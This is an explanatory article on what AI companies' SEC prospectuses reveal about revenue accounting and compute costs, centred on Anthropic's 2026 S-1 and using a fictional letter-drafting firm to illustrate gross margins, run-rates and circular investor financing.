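# What AI company prospectuses and valuations show about compute costs, and who gains the economic value of AI

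## What a prospectus discloses and which AI companies have published one

A company must publish a prospectus before it can sell shares to the public. In the United States, the prospectus makes up most of Form S-1, which the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Since 2025, several companies that build AI models or supply the hardware behind them have published one. The most informative filing comes from Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, which filed publicly on 26 October 2026, amended the filing on 2 November and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Before Anthropic's filing, outsiders who wanted to know what it costs to run a leading AI developer had to rely mostly on leaks and what the companies chose to announce.

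Readers can use these documents to answer much of the question of how much a company spends to build a model and respond to each request, and whether customers pay enough to cover it. The documents show only the seller's share of the gains from AI. If a law firm pays $200 a month for an AI system that saves it $2,000 of work, the seller's accounts include only the $200. The remaining $1,800 goes to the firm, or to its clients if competition forces its fees down. Economists have to estimate those gains by other means.

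### What goes into a Form S-1

According to the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024), an S-1 has two parts. Part I is the prospectus, which the company must deliver to everyone who is offered or buys the shares. Part II contains additional documents that the company files with the SEC but does not have to give investors. Regulation S-X governs the financial statements, and Regulation S-K governs nearly everything else. The company must also include any other information needed to keep the rest from being misleading.

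The accounts are the most important part of a prospectus for understanding compute costs. An independent auditor checks them and gives an opinion on them. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* says that most companies must provide three years of audited accounts, while small companies and "emerging growth" companies (those with revenue below $1.235 billion) may provide two. The emerging-growth box on the front page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is empty, so the lighter rules do not apply. The auditor's opinion covers full years, and half-year figures are normally unaudited. The numbers that drew the most attention in Anthropic's filing cover January to June 2026.

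In a section headed "Management's Discussion and Analysis", executives explain why the figures changed from one period to the next. A reader might learn there whether costs rose because the company gained customers or because it bought more computing capacity for research.

Regulation S-K also requires companies to describe the material factors that make their shares risky. These descriptions took up a page and a half for Microsoft in 1986, 22 pages for Meta in 2012 and 75 pages for the health-data company Tempus AI in 2024, according to the law firm Cooley's *Top Five Common S-1 Pitfalls* (2025). After reading Anthropic's filing closely, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called such documents "mostly repetitious boilerplate" but added that some parts do matter (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Companies disclose awkward facts in a prospectus because omitting them invites lawsuits. CoreWeave,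 which rents out AI chips, disclosed that two customers had supplied 77% of its latest annual revenue (Fortune, 2025). It also warned of material weaknesses in its financial reporting, meaning flaws in its internal checks serious enough to let a significant error through.

Securities Lawyer 101's *Guide to Preparing SEC Form S-1* (2026) lists material contracts, the agreements on which a business depends, among the exhibits a company must assemble. For an AI developer, these can include very large purchases of computing capacity. The company may black out terms that it treats as private and that investors do not need, so the hourly price of a particular chip can stay hidden even when the contract is public.

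Much of a prospectus is unrelated to cost. Most of the front page of Anthropic's prospectus covers control of the company, including a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

### From private draft to final price

A company can begin going public by sending the SEC a confidential draft. The SEC staff reply with comments, also confidential, and the company can still drop the plan without publishing its accounts. Anthropic announced its own draft in June 2026 in two short paragraphs. The draft gave it "the option to go public", and it had not yet set a price or a number of shares.

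The public filing comes next, and anyone can then read it on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. The cover of Anthropic's October filing carries the standard warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and it leaves the share price blank. The company may not sell any shares until the SEC declares the filing effective.

After first filing an S-1, the company files amendments, each known as an S-1/A, to answer the SEC's comments or add newer results. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, does not yet give an offer price. Some of its changes are small. For example, Anthropic changed the front page so that a special class of employee shares is created just before the offering is completed, instead of on completion. An amendment can also change a number, so anyone quoting a figure should check which version it comes from.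 The offer price appears in a final prospectus, which the company files once the SEC has cleared the sale.

The SEC also publishes its staff's comment letters, but no sooner than 20 business days after the filing takes effect. Outsiders therefore cannot see which of Anthropic's disclosures the staff questioned until mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

### Why a filing is better evidence than a leak

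The main reason is legal liability. The company, its directors, the banks that sell the shares and the auditor can all be sued if a prospectus contains a serious misstatement or omits something important. Nobody carries that liability for a slide deck that reaches a newspaper, and a company's blog post about its growth is not held to the same standard. SEC staff also read the filing and challenge disclosures that look thin or conflict with accounting standards.

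This protection has limits. The SEC does not vouch for the figures, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries a notice that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence. The SEC also calls a prospectus a "selling" document, and the company chooses its order, emphasis and charts.

The leaked revenue figures for Anthropic turned out to be fairly accurate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page the investment platform put together before the filing, collected press reports of $4.8 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026 and a company projection of $10.9 billion for the second, a total of $15.7 billion. Anthropic reported $16.28 billion for the same six months in its S-1, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, so the leaked total was less than 4% below the reported figure. Outsiders could not have known this before the filing,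 and Augment warned that none of its figures had been audited and that some definitions were loose.

Even after a company files, its most recent results may be available only through leaks. Anthropic's October filing covered results only through June. Two days later, Mowshowitz discussed third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, a figure that had come out through Bloomberg. Bloomberg also had an "adjusted" operating margin, which excludes certain costs. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding the quarter. Mowshowitz disagreed because the company had filed only 26 days after the quarter closed, which he thought was too soon to produce full statements to the standard of an S-1. He expected the results in the next amendment. His explanation seems more likely than the accusation. A filing goes out of date quickly when revenue grows by almost half in three months.

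### The basic terms, in one small company's accounts

Tern, a fictional company, sells software that uses an AI model to draft letters for law firms. Tern first has to train the model by running huge amounts of text through specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Each time a customer asks for a letter, Tern runs the finished model to write it, which is called inference. Both training and inference use compute, the computing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that Tern rents from another company.

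Tern bills by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Last year its customers used two trillion tokens at $10 per million, which brought in $20 million.

| Tern's year | $ million | What the line contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 20 | What customers paid |
| Cost of revenue | −8 | 6 for inference, 2 for customer support and payment fees |
| Research expense | −18 | 12 for training and experiments, 6 for researchers' pay |
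| Sales and administration | −4 | Advertising, lawyers, office rent |
| Operating loss | −10 | What remains |

Cost of revenue is the expense of delivering what Tern sold. Subtracting it from revenue leaves a gross profit of $12 million, which is 60% of revenue. This percentage is the gross margin. Despite that healthy-looking margin, Tern lost $10 million because it spent more on research than its entire gross profit. Its compute spending was split between cost of revenue ($6 million) and research expense ($12 million), and totaled 90 cents for every dollar of revenue. The gross margin reflects only the compute in cost of revenue, so it leaves out two thirds of the total.

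Two other details make such accounts harder to interpret. If Tern lets some people use the product for free and records the cost of serving them under sales expenses instead of cost of revenue, its gross margin rises but its operating loss doesn't change. American accounting rules also generally require Tern to count research spending as an expense in the year it spends the money, although the resulting model may earn revenue for a year or more afterwards. A fast-growing developer therefore deducts the cost of developing its next model from the revenue earned by its last one.

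Anthropic's accounts have the same structure with larger numbers. Alongside its $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, Kahn reported $2.4 billion in cost of revenue for the tokens it served to customers and $9.7 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. Anthropic therefore spent about four times as much on compute for future models as on compute for serving paying customers.

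### Which AI companies have filed

Not all of the filers build models. In order of listing:

- CoreWeave (2025), the chip-rental company, filed its S-1 on 3 March 2025. It priced its shares at $40 on 27 March, in a sale worth $1.5 billion, and began trading on Nasdaq the next day.
- Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of AI models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They published prospectuses under the Hong Kong exchange's rules instead of an S-1, and their accounts do not follow American standards, so a line with the same name may not contain quite the same costs.
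- Cerebras (2026), an American designer of AI chips, priced 30 million shares at $185 on 13 May 2026, for $5.55 billion, with Nasdaq trading due the following day. By June it had published its first results as a listed company, and its shares fell, as Wheatley (2026), in *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report*, recorded.
- SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI, published its S-1 in May 2026 and listed in June. It raised $85 billion, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*.
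- Anthropic submitted its confidential draft in June 2026, published its S-1 on 26 October and its first S-1/A on 2 November, and started trading on 19 November under the symbol ANT. The sale broke the record for a first offering of shares, as Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported.

These companies occupy different places in the same supply chain, so one company's cost may be another's revenue. Cerebras sells chips, CoreWeave rents them out, and Anthropic buys capacity from others. SpaceX develops models, and Kahn noted that its AI arm is also one of the suppliers from which Anthropic has agreed to buy computing capacity. The CoreWeave and Cerebras filings are therefore evidence of what sellers of compute earn. The Anthropic, Zhipu and MiniMax documents are more useful than SpaceX's for studying the costs of developing and selling a model,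 because SpaceX's overall results combine xAI with rockets and satellites.

Google, Meta and Microsoft also develop models, but they listed years ago, and their annual reports combine AI with advertising, cloud services and software. A newly listed company that does little except AI gives a much clearer view of AI's finances. It also has to report every quarter for as long as its shares trade.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a major AI company that has not published a prospectus. It announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft, saying "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In the same statement, it said that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, telling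 Fortune that, given everything happening with AI safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", as Ma reported.

OpenAI's accounts are public anyway, though not by its own choice. The writer Ed Zitron obtained its audited 2025 statement, which put the operating loss at $20.92 billion, and the Financial Times verified the statement. The investment newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, treats the figures as "reported, not filed". An auditor checked them, so they deserve more trust than figures in a slide deck. But OpenAI has not published them in a prospectus, which would include management's account of why the numbers changed and the contracts behind the largest costs.

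## What AI companies count as revenue

Tern's accounts began with $20 million of revenue. For a fast-growing AI company, the revenue reported in headlines often differs from the revenue in its accounts. In November 2026, news reports put Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion, while its latest full-year accounts showed $4.6 billion. Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things.

### One contract, five figures

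Suppose a law firm signs a two-year contract with Tern on 1 December for $1,000 a month. The firm cannot cancel, and it pays for the first year up front. On 31 December Tern could describe this contract in five ways.

| Measure | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bookings | $24,000 | Everything the firm has signed up to pay |
| Cash received | $12,000 | The first year, paid in advance |
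| Recognised revenue | $1,000 | The one month that Tern has delivered |
| Run-rate revenue | $12,000 | December's revenue times twelve |
| Remaining performance obligations | $23,000 | What Tern has sold but not yet delivered |

Recognised revenue is the revenue figure in audited accounts. A company may count a sale only as it delivers the service, so Tern has recognised only $1,000 of the $12,000 it has received. It records the other $11,000 as deferred revenue, a liability, because it still owes the customer the service. Remaining performance obligations combine deferred revenue with non-cancelable amounts that the company has not yet recognised (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026). For Tern, that is the $11,000 plus the $12,000 due for the second year.

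If the firm instead pays by the token, with no minimum, it adds nothing to Tern's bookings or remaining performance obligations, even if it becomes Tern's biggest customer. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage.

Accounting rules don't define bookings or run-rate, so each company chooses how to calculate them. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said before Anthropic filed that neither its run-rate figures nor OpenAI's would pass an audit by a major accounting firm, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*.

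### Why the run-rate can be several times the reported year

If Tern's sales grew 20% every month last year, its monthly revenue rose from about $0.5 million in January to $3.75 million in December, for a total of $20 million. Multiplying December's revenue by twelve gives a run-rate of $45 million, more than double what Tern earned in the year. If sales keep growing at that pace, the run-rate will be about $135 million by June. Tern could then accurately report a run-rate nearly seven times the revenue in its latest full-year accounts.

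A run-rate equals next year's revenue only if sales stay flat. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, as capefearadvisors noted, roughly twice its recognised revenue for that year. That was far too low as a forecast for 2026, since Anthropic recognised $33.2 billion in the first nine months alone. Its run-rate was about $81 billion as of 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If that figure is October's revenue multiplied by twelve, Anthropic took in about $6.75 billion that month, compared with an average of $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter.

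The $81 billion could also prove too high. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a warning in the same filing that growth may slow sharply. Anthropic's revenue over the next year would still exceed $81 billion if growth slowed, but it would fall short if usage fell, and customers who pay by the token can cut their usage within days.

### Anthropic's recognised revenue

| Period | Revenue | Compared with a year earlier |
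| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41 million | First year of commercial sales |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9 times |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 12 times |
| January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 13 times |

The audit covers only the three full years. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports the annual numbers. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), a critique by the two directors of the AI Disclosures Project, gives the nine-month total.

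Anthropic's November amendment added the third-quarter results that people had accused the company of hiding. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion, slightly above the $16.8 billion that had leaked. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. This was the first time in the filing that a quarter had added fewer dollars than the one before it. Revenue still grew 47% in three months, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown, but a projection based on the second quarter's growth would have been too high.

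### A $100 sale recorded two ways

Many businesses buy Claude through their existing cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run a marketplace where customers can add Anthropic's models to their bill.

Suppose a hospital buys $100 of Claude usage through Amazon's marketplace. Amazon keeps $16 and passes $84 to Anthropic, which spends $20 running the model. Anthropic could record the sale as $100 of revenue (gross) or $84 (net).

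| | Gross | Net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cost of running the model | −$20 | −$20 |
| Gross profit | $80 | $64 |
| Amazon's fee, as a selling expense | −$16 | – |
| Left to pay for everything else | $64 | $64 |

Anthropic ends up with $64 whether it records revenue gross or net. Gross recording makes revenue 19% higher and raises the gross margin from 76% to 80%, because the company deducts the fee after calculating gross profit.

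The choice depends on whether the seller is the "principal", which controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, or an "agent". Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on the case they make to the SEC (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026).

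Anthropic records sales through partners gross, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Anthropic argues that it is the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that relays Reuters' reading of a confidential draft of the prospectus. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic kept this method in the public filing.

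In an internal memo in April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic's run-rate was about $8 billion too high because of how Anthropic counted sales shared with cloud partners (Fortune, 2026). The known fees are too small to explain a gap that large. Anthropic's announced run-rate passed $30 billion at around that time. If about half of that came through cloud marketplaces, the cloud companies would have had to keep more than half of every marketplace dollar to produce an $8 billion gap.

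Reuters calculated a much smaller fee. It estimated that Anthropic made $2.16 billion in sales through Amazon and Google in 2025 and paid them about $351 million, or 16% of those sales. Subtracting these fees from revenue would therefore have lowered Anthropic's 2025 total by less than 8%. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a similar range of 6–10%.

In September Axios compared annualised revenue of $65 billion at Anthropic with $40 billion at OpenAI. Putting Anthropic's revenue on a net basis would still leave it $19–21 billion ahead, so the accounting difference explains less than a quarter of the gap. It would matter a great deal if the two companies were close. The fee could have changed in 2026, though, and Anthropic has not published what it pays each partner.

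### Who the customers are and how easily they can leave

Enterprise customers who pay by usage supplied about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's first-half revenue, Kahn reported. The mix was similar in 2025, when usage fees brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), another Chinese account of the draft. Anthropic said in the draft it expects usage to supply the vast majority of revenue for the foreseeable future.

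Rijo reported that, as of 30 September, about 250 of these customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months, and more than 1,900 had spent over $1 million. In 2025, two customers that Anthropic did not name each supplied 12% of its revenue, or about $550 million.

Some investors guessed that the two customers were Cursor, a code-writing tool, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Nobody has confirmed this. If the guess is right, Anthropic's exposure is greater than 12% suggests, because both products also offer models from its rivals and could steer users elsewhere without ending any contract. Those percentages date from a year when Anthropic was much smaller. A customer still spending $550 million a year would now account for under 2% of sales.

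Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, Kahn found. At the end of June, its remaining performance obligations, meaning contracted revenue it had not yet earned, stood at $10.8 billion, less than its revenue for the second quarter. Anthropic has committed to pay its computing suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. It has been trying to narrow the mismatch by offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign non-cancelable, multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

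So far, customers who are free to change their spending have increased it. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of 30 September, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. This is strong evidence that customers found the product useful during a boom, but much weaker evidence of what they would do in a downturn, because companies that increased their usage without signing a commitment can cut it just as quickly. A better test would be whether customers stay when a rival offers a better or cheaper model.

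Cloud marketplaces supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Strauss and O'Reilly cited 44% from the November amendment, which suggests that the share fell in the third quarter, though they did not give the period the figure covers. The marketplaces give Anthropic a sales force it could not easily build and customers who already have an account. Anthropic also relies on the cloud companies to collect payments. Amazon and Google were due to collect 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025, 龙 reported. Anthropic also disclosed that the cloud companies can see its prices and contract terms, which could affect how they allocate computing capacity and how hard they promote its models.

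### When money moves in a circle

Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes. Before the offering, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of it and Google 13.7%, mostly in non-voting shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Anthropic has promised Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing, according to the total in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). All three companies also develop models that compete with Anthropic's.

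Critics call such arrangements circular. Whether they inflate anything depends on whose revenue one is looking at and where the money started.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 million in Tern in exchange for shares, and Tern spends all of it renting that company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 million of sales but has no more cash than before, because its own investment paid for those sales. If Tern never finds customers, the sales reflect no outside demand. Tern's own revenue is unaffected, because an investment doesn't count as a sale.

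Tern's revenue would be inflated if the investor also bought Tern's letters without needing them. About 9% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two of its own investors, with $867 million from the Japanese technology group SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors. Those purchases may well be genuine, but an investor has a reason to buy that an ordinary customer lacks, so this revenue is weaker evidence of demand.

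When a hospital buys Claude through Amazon's marketplace, the hospital supplies the money, and Amazon handles the payment and keeps a fee. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through companies that own part of Anthropic or supply it. This makes Anthropic dependent on those companies, but the customer demand is real.

The circular flow of money is more of a problem for judging the suppliers. In 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on $4.6 billion of revenue, so investors' money must have paid a large part of its computing bills, and the cloud companies booked those payments as sales. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so by then its customers were covering the bills as they came due. Investing ahead of demand is ordinary finance if the customers eventually arrive, and many of Anthropic's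 have. Paying for the capacity it has ordered for future years still depends on customers it does not yet have.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the contracts attached to the filing that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. That money depends on Anthropic's sales to customers other than its investors and suppliers. By contrast, Anthropic can draw on Amazon's credit facility as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and can use the money to pay for that capacity.

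The chipmaker Broadcom has gone furthest, agreeing to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for the quarterly fees on leased equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying. Broadcom will therefore receive cash for the fees covered by the notes only if Anthropic can later repay or refinance them.

Amazon also reports profit when the value of its stake in Anthropic rises, even though no customer has bought anything. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Amazon valued the stake at roughly $74 billion, based on a price that new investors had paid in February. Gains in the stake's value don't enter Anthropic's revenue, and they can reverse.

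### The contracts Anthropic did not file

Strauss and O'Reilly argued on 3 November that outsiders cannot properly examine these relationships. Anthropic had not disclosed how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft or how much it earns through each of them. It also had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from them, although SEC rules require companies to file material contracts. They also criticised the lack of data on tokens.

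Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its S-1, including a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Many prices and targets are blacked out. Readers can see in some detail how the partners put money into Anthropic, but not how much has gone back to them. They know the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with each cloud company, but they can learn little from this about past payments or what happens if a supplier delivers late.

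According to capefearadvisors, OpenAI's leaked accounts show that about 81% of its cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, as did close to half of its $34 billion in total costs. Anthropic's investors have no equivalent figure for Amazon or Google.

Anthropic probably has a commercial reason for keeping the contracts private, since publishing them would let Amazon and Google each see what the other charges. But companies may black out prices, so this is a weak reason to withhold whole documents. In May 2026, SEC staff questioned a similar omission by SpaceX, asking what consideration it had given to filing its computing contract with Anthropic, which was worth $1.25 billion a month.

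The criticism describes the filing as it stood after the first amendment. Anthropic amended it again on 10 November, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) followed on 17 November, two days before trading began. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the 10 November version with what Anthropic's partners had told the SEC during the year. It counted 18 relationships in which a company supplied Anthropic, invested in it or hosted its computers, and found that the two sides had named each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Akamai, a cloud company, had disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus did not mention Akamai.

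## How much compute each dollar of revenue uses

Tern, the fictional letter-drafting company, spent 90 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic publishes the inverse, revenue divided by compute expense, and calls it compute efficiency. Tern's would be 1.11. Compute efficiency rises as the compute cost per dollar of revenue falls.

Both versions count all the compute a company pays for, including compute for research, so Tern can't improve either figure by moving a cost from one line of its accounts to another. A figure under a dollar doesn't mean a company makes a profit, because it has other costs. After paying for compute, Tern has 10 cents of each dollar left for its researchers, lawyers and rent.

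### Anthropic's ratio, quarter by quarter

Parekh calculated from the filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue at the start of 2025. That fell to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, then rose again.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Compute per dollar of revenue | Compute efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $2.51 | 0.40 |
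| April–June 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $1.77 | 0.57 |
| July–September 2025 | 1.38 | – | – | – |
| October–December 2025 | about 2.1 | about 3.0 | $1.45 | 0.69 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $0.72 | 1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $0.48 | 2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $0.58 | 1.72 |

Some of these entries come from subtraction or division. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives half-year totals of $2.334 billion for 2025 and $8.945 billion for 2026, and subtracting one quarter from each total gives the other. This method can't give a figure for the third quarter of 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the efficiency figure for the end of 2025 as both 0.69 and 67 cents, so the cost per dollar that quarter could have been $1.49 instead of $1.45.

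Anthropic's compute spending fell to 48 cents per dollar of revenue because revenue grew faster than spending. In the second quarter of 2026, compute spending was four times what it had been a year earlier, while revenue was almost fifteen times as high. The ratio fell fastest at the turn of the year, when revenue more than doubled in a single quarter and compute spending rose by perhaps 15%.

The change in the third quarter is clearer when added compute is compared with added revenue. Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic added $6.8 billion of revenue and $2.2 billion of compute, or 32 cents of compute per added dollar of revenue. Between the second and third, it added $5.4 billion of revenue and $4.3 billion of compute, or 80 cents per added dollar. If each further dollar of revenue also took 80 cents of compute, the overall ratio would keep rising towards 80 cents.

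Anthropic also counts the full price of sales through cloud marketplaces as revenue, including the share the cloud companies keep. This makes its compute use per dollar of revenue look somewhat lower than it would at a company that counts only its own share. Marketplace sales made up nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If the cloud companies kept 16% of those sales, as Reuters estimated for 2025, Anthropic's revenue after their share would have been about $15 billion for the half-year, and each dollar of it would have used just under 60 cents of compute instead of 55.

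### Five billion dollars of compute at short notice

Anthropic typically signs for computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. On that timetable, it had to order the capacity for July to September 2026 during the first nine months of 2025, when its quarterly revenue was between $0.38 billion and $1.38 billion. By the time the capacity arrived, quarterly revenue was $16.96 billion. Ordering enough for that much growth would have been reckless, and Anthropic had to find much of the additional capacity at short notice.

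Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its total compute bill. It said in its amended filing that this capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

Anthropic did not publish how much more its short-term purchases cost. But assuming the second quarter included none, we can calculate how large the premium would have to be to explain the rise in the ratio.

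| If short-term compute cost this much extra | The same capacity at long-term prices | Third-quarter compute per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $4.0 billion | 52 cents |
| 50% | $3.3 billion | 48 cents |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | 43 cents |

A premium of about 50% would therefore explain the whole rise from 48 to 58 cents. If the premium was smaller, part of the rise must have come from Anthropic using more compute for each dollar it earned. The assumption probably makes the premium seem to explain slightly more of the rise than it did, because Anthropic's first filing already mentioned short-term purchases, and some of them may have been made in the second quarter.

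*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its underlying efficiency improved and that the extra capacity "partially offset" the improvement. A partial offset would have left revenue per dollar of compute higher than before, but it fell from 2.08 to 1.72, so the extra capacity must have more than offset any improvement. Whether efficiency improved at all depends on the premium, which investors don't know.

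Price cuts explain a smaller part of the change. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Adding that money back would lower the ratio to 56 cents, so the cuts account for about 2 of the 10 cents. This is a rough upper estimate of their effect, since some customers presumably used more because prices were lower.

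SpaceX seems more likely than smaller cloud providers to have sold Anthropic the expensive capacity. Dina repeats a suggestion from the news site TechCrunch that the weaker margins came from deals with smaller providers, such as Nscale in Britain. But SpaceX's accounts for the same quarter include $5,028 million from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors noticed how closely that amount matches Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute but did not go beyond Bloomberg's report, because neither company's filing connects the two. If the SpaceX payments count as short-term compute, they account for the entire $5.0 billion, leaving none for Nscale. They could count as short-term even though the agreements run to 2029, because either side can end them with 90 days' notice after the first few months.

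TechCrunch called the dip in margins more likely a blip than a lasting problem. The argument for this is that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips and runs them in data centres dedicated to its use. But deliveries under the largest recent chip lease, worth $63 billion, don't start until 2027. If demand keeps exceeding its forecasts, Anthropic will also keep having to buy extra capacity at short notice and at high prices.

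Anthropic could also commit to more compute than it needs. Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that leases aircraft and must start paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it has passengers. Revenue can therefore fall much faster than compute costs. For example, Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If it had cut them all off and found nobody else to use the capacity, its compute cost for those nine months would have risen from 57 cents per dollar of revenue to about 60. Other customers would probably have used the capacity in a shortage, but they would not have in a slump.

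Compute expense per dollar of revenue may soon become harder to compare with earlier quarters. Until recently Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now leases more of the equipment itself, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that the accounts treat these leases more like an investment. American rules split the cost of a lease that is close to a purchase into a charge for using up the equipment and interest on the money owed. The interest is normally not counted in operating expenses. If the same happens with Anthropic's leases, the ratio will fall a little even if chips get no cheaper.

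### How much goes to customers and how much to research

Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers, according to Downing's (2026) analysis for Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

The filing lists total compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the half-year, so research computing alone can't have been $9.7 billion, as Kahn reports in Fortune. The $9.7 billion is most likely Anthropic's total research and development expense, including researchers' pay. Comparing it with Kahn's $2.4 billion for serving customers would therefore overstate research computing, making it look four times as large.

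The other figures fit that reading. If $2.4 billion of compute served customers, that was 27% of the compute bill, consistent with Downing's "less than a third". At most $6.5 billion was then left for research compute, and the remaining $3.2 billion or more of research expense would be pay and other costs. Anthropic's company-wide personnel costs were $1.857 billion in the second quarter, so $3.2 billion over six months is plausible, though a little high for researchers' pay alone. Research compute was therefore at most about 2.7 times the compute for paying customers.

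Per dollar of revenue, this comes to about 15 cents of compute to serve customers and up to 40 cents for everything else.

The split is an estimate because the same chips do both jobs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software Anthropic has built to assign work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD in several companies' data centres. A chip might answer customers' questions in the afternoon and run an experiment overnight, and the supplier sends one bill covering both.

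Suppose the chips behind Tern's $18 million compute bill spend 30% of their time writing letters for customers, 60% on research, and 10% idle, because Tern needs spare capacity for busy mornings. Its accountants could split the idle time in proportion to use, which makes the compute cost of serving customers $6 million, the figure in Tern's accounts. They could assign all the idle time to customers, on the grounds that the spare capacity exists only for them, which makes it $7.2 million. Or they could assign it all to research, on the grounds that research would have used the chips anyway, which makes it $5.4 million. Each method is defensible, and Tern's gross margin ranges from 54% to 63% depending on the choice. Total compute is 90 cents per dollar of revenue under all three.

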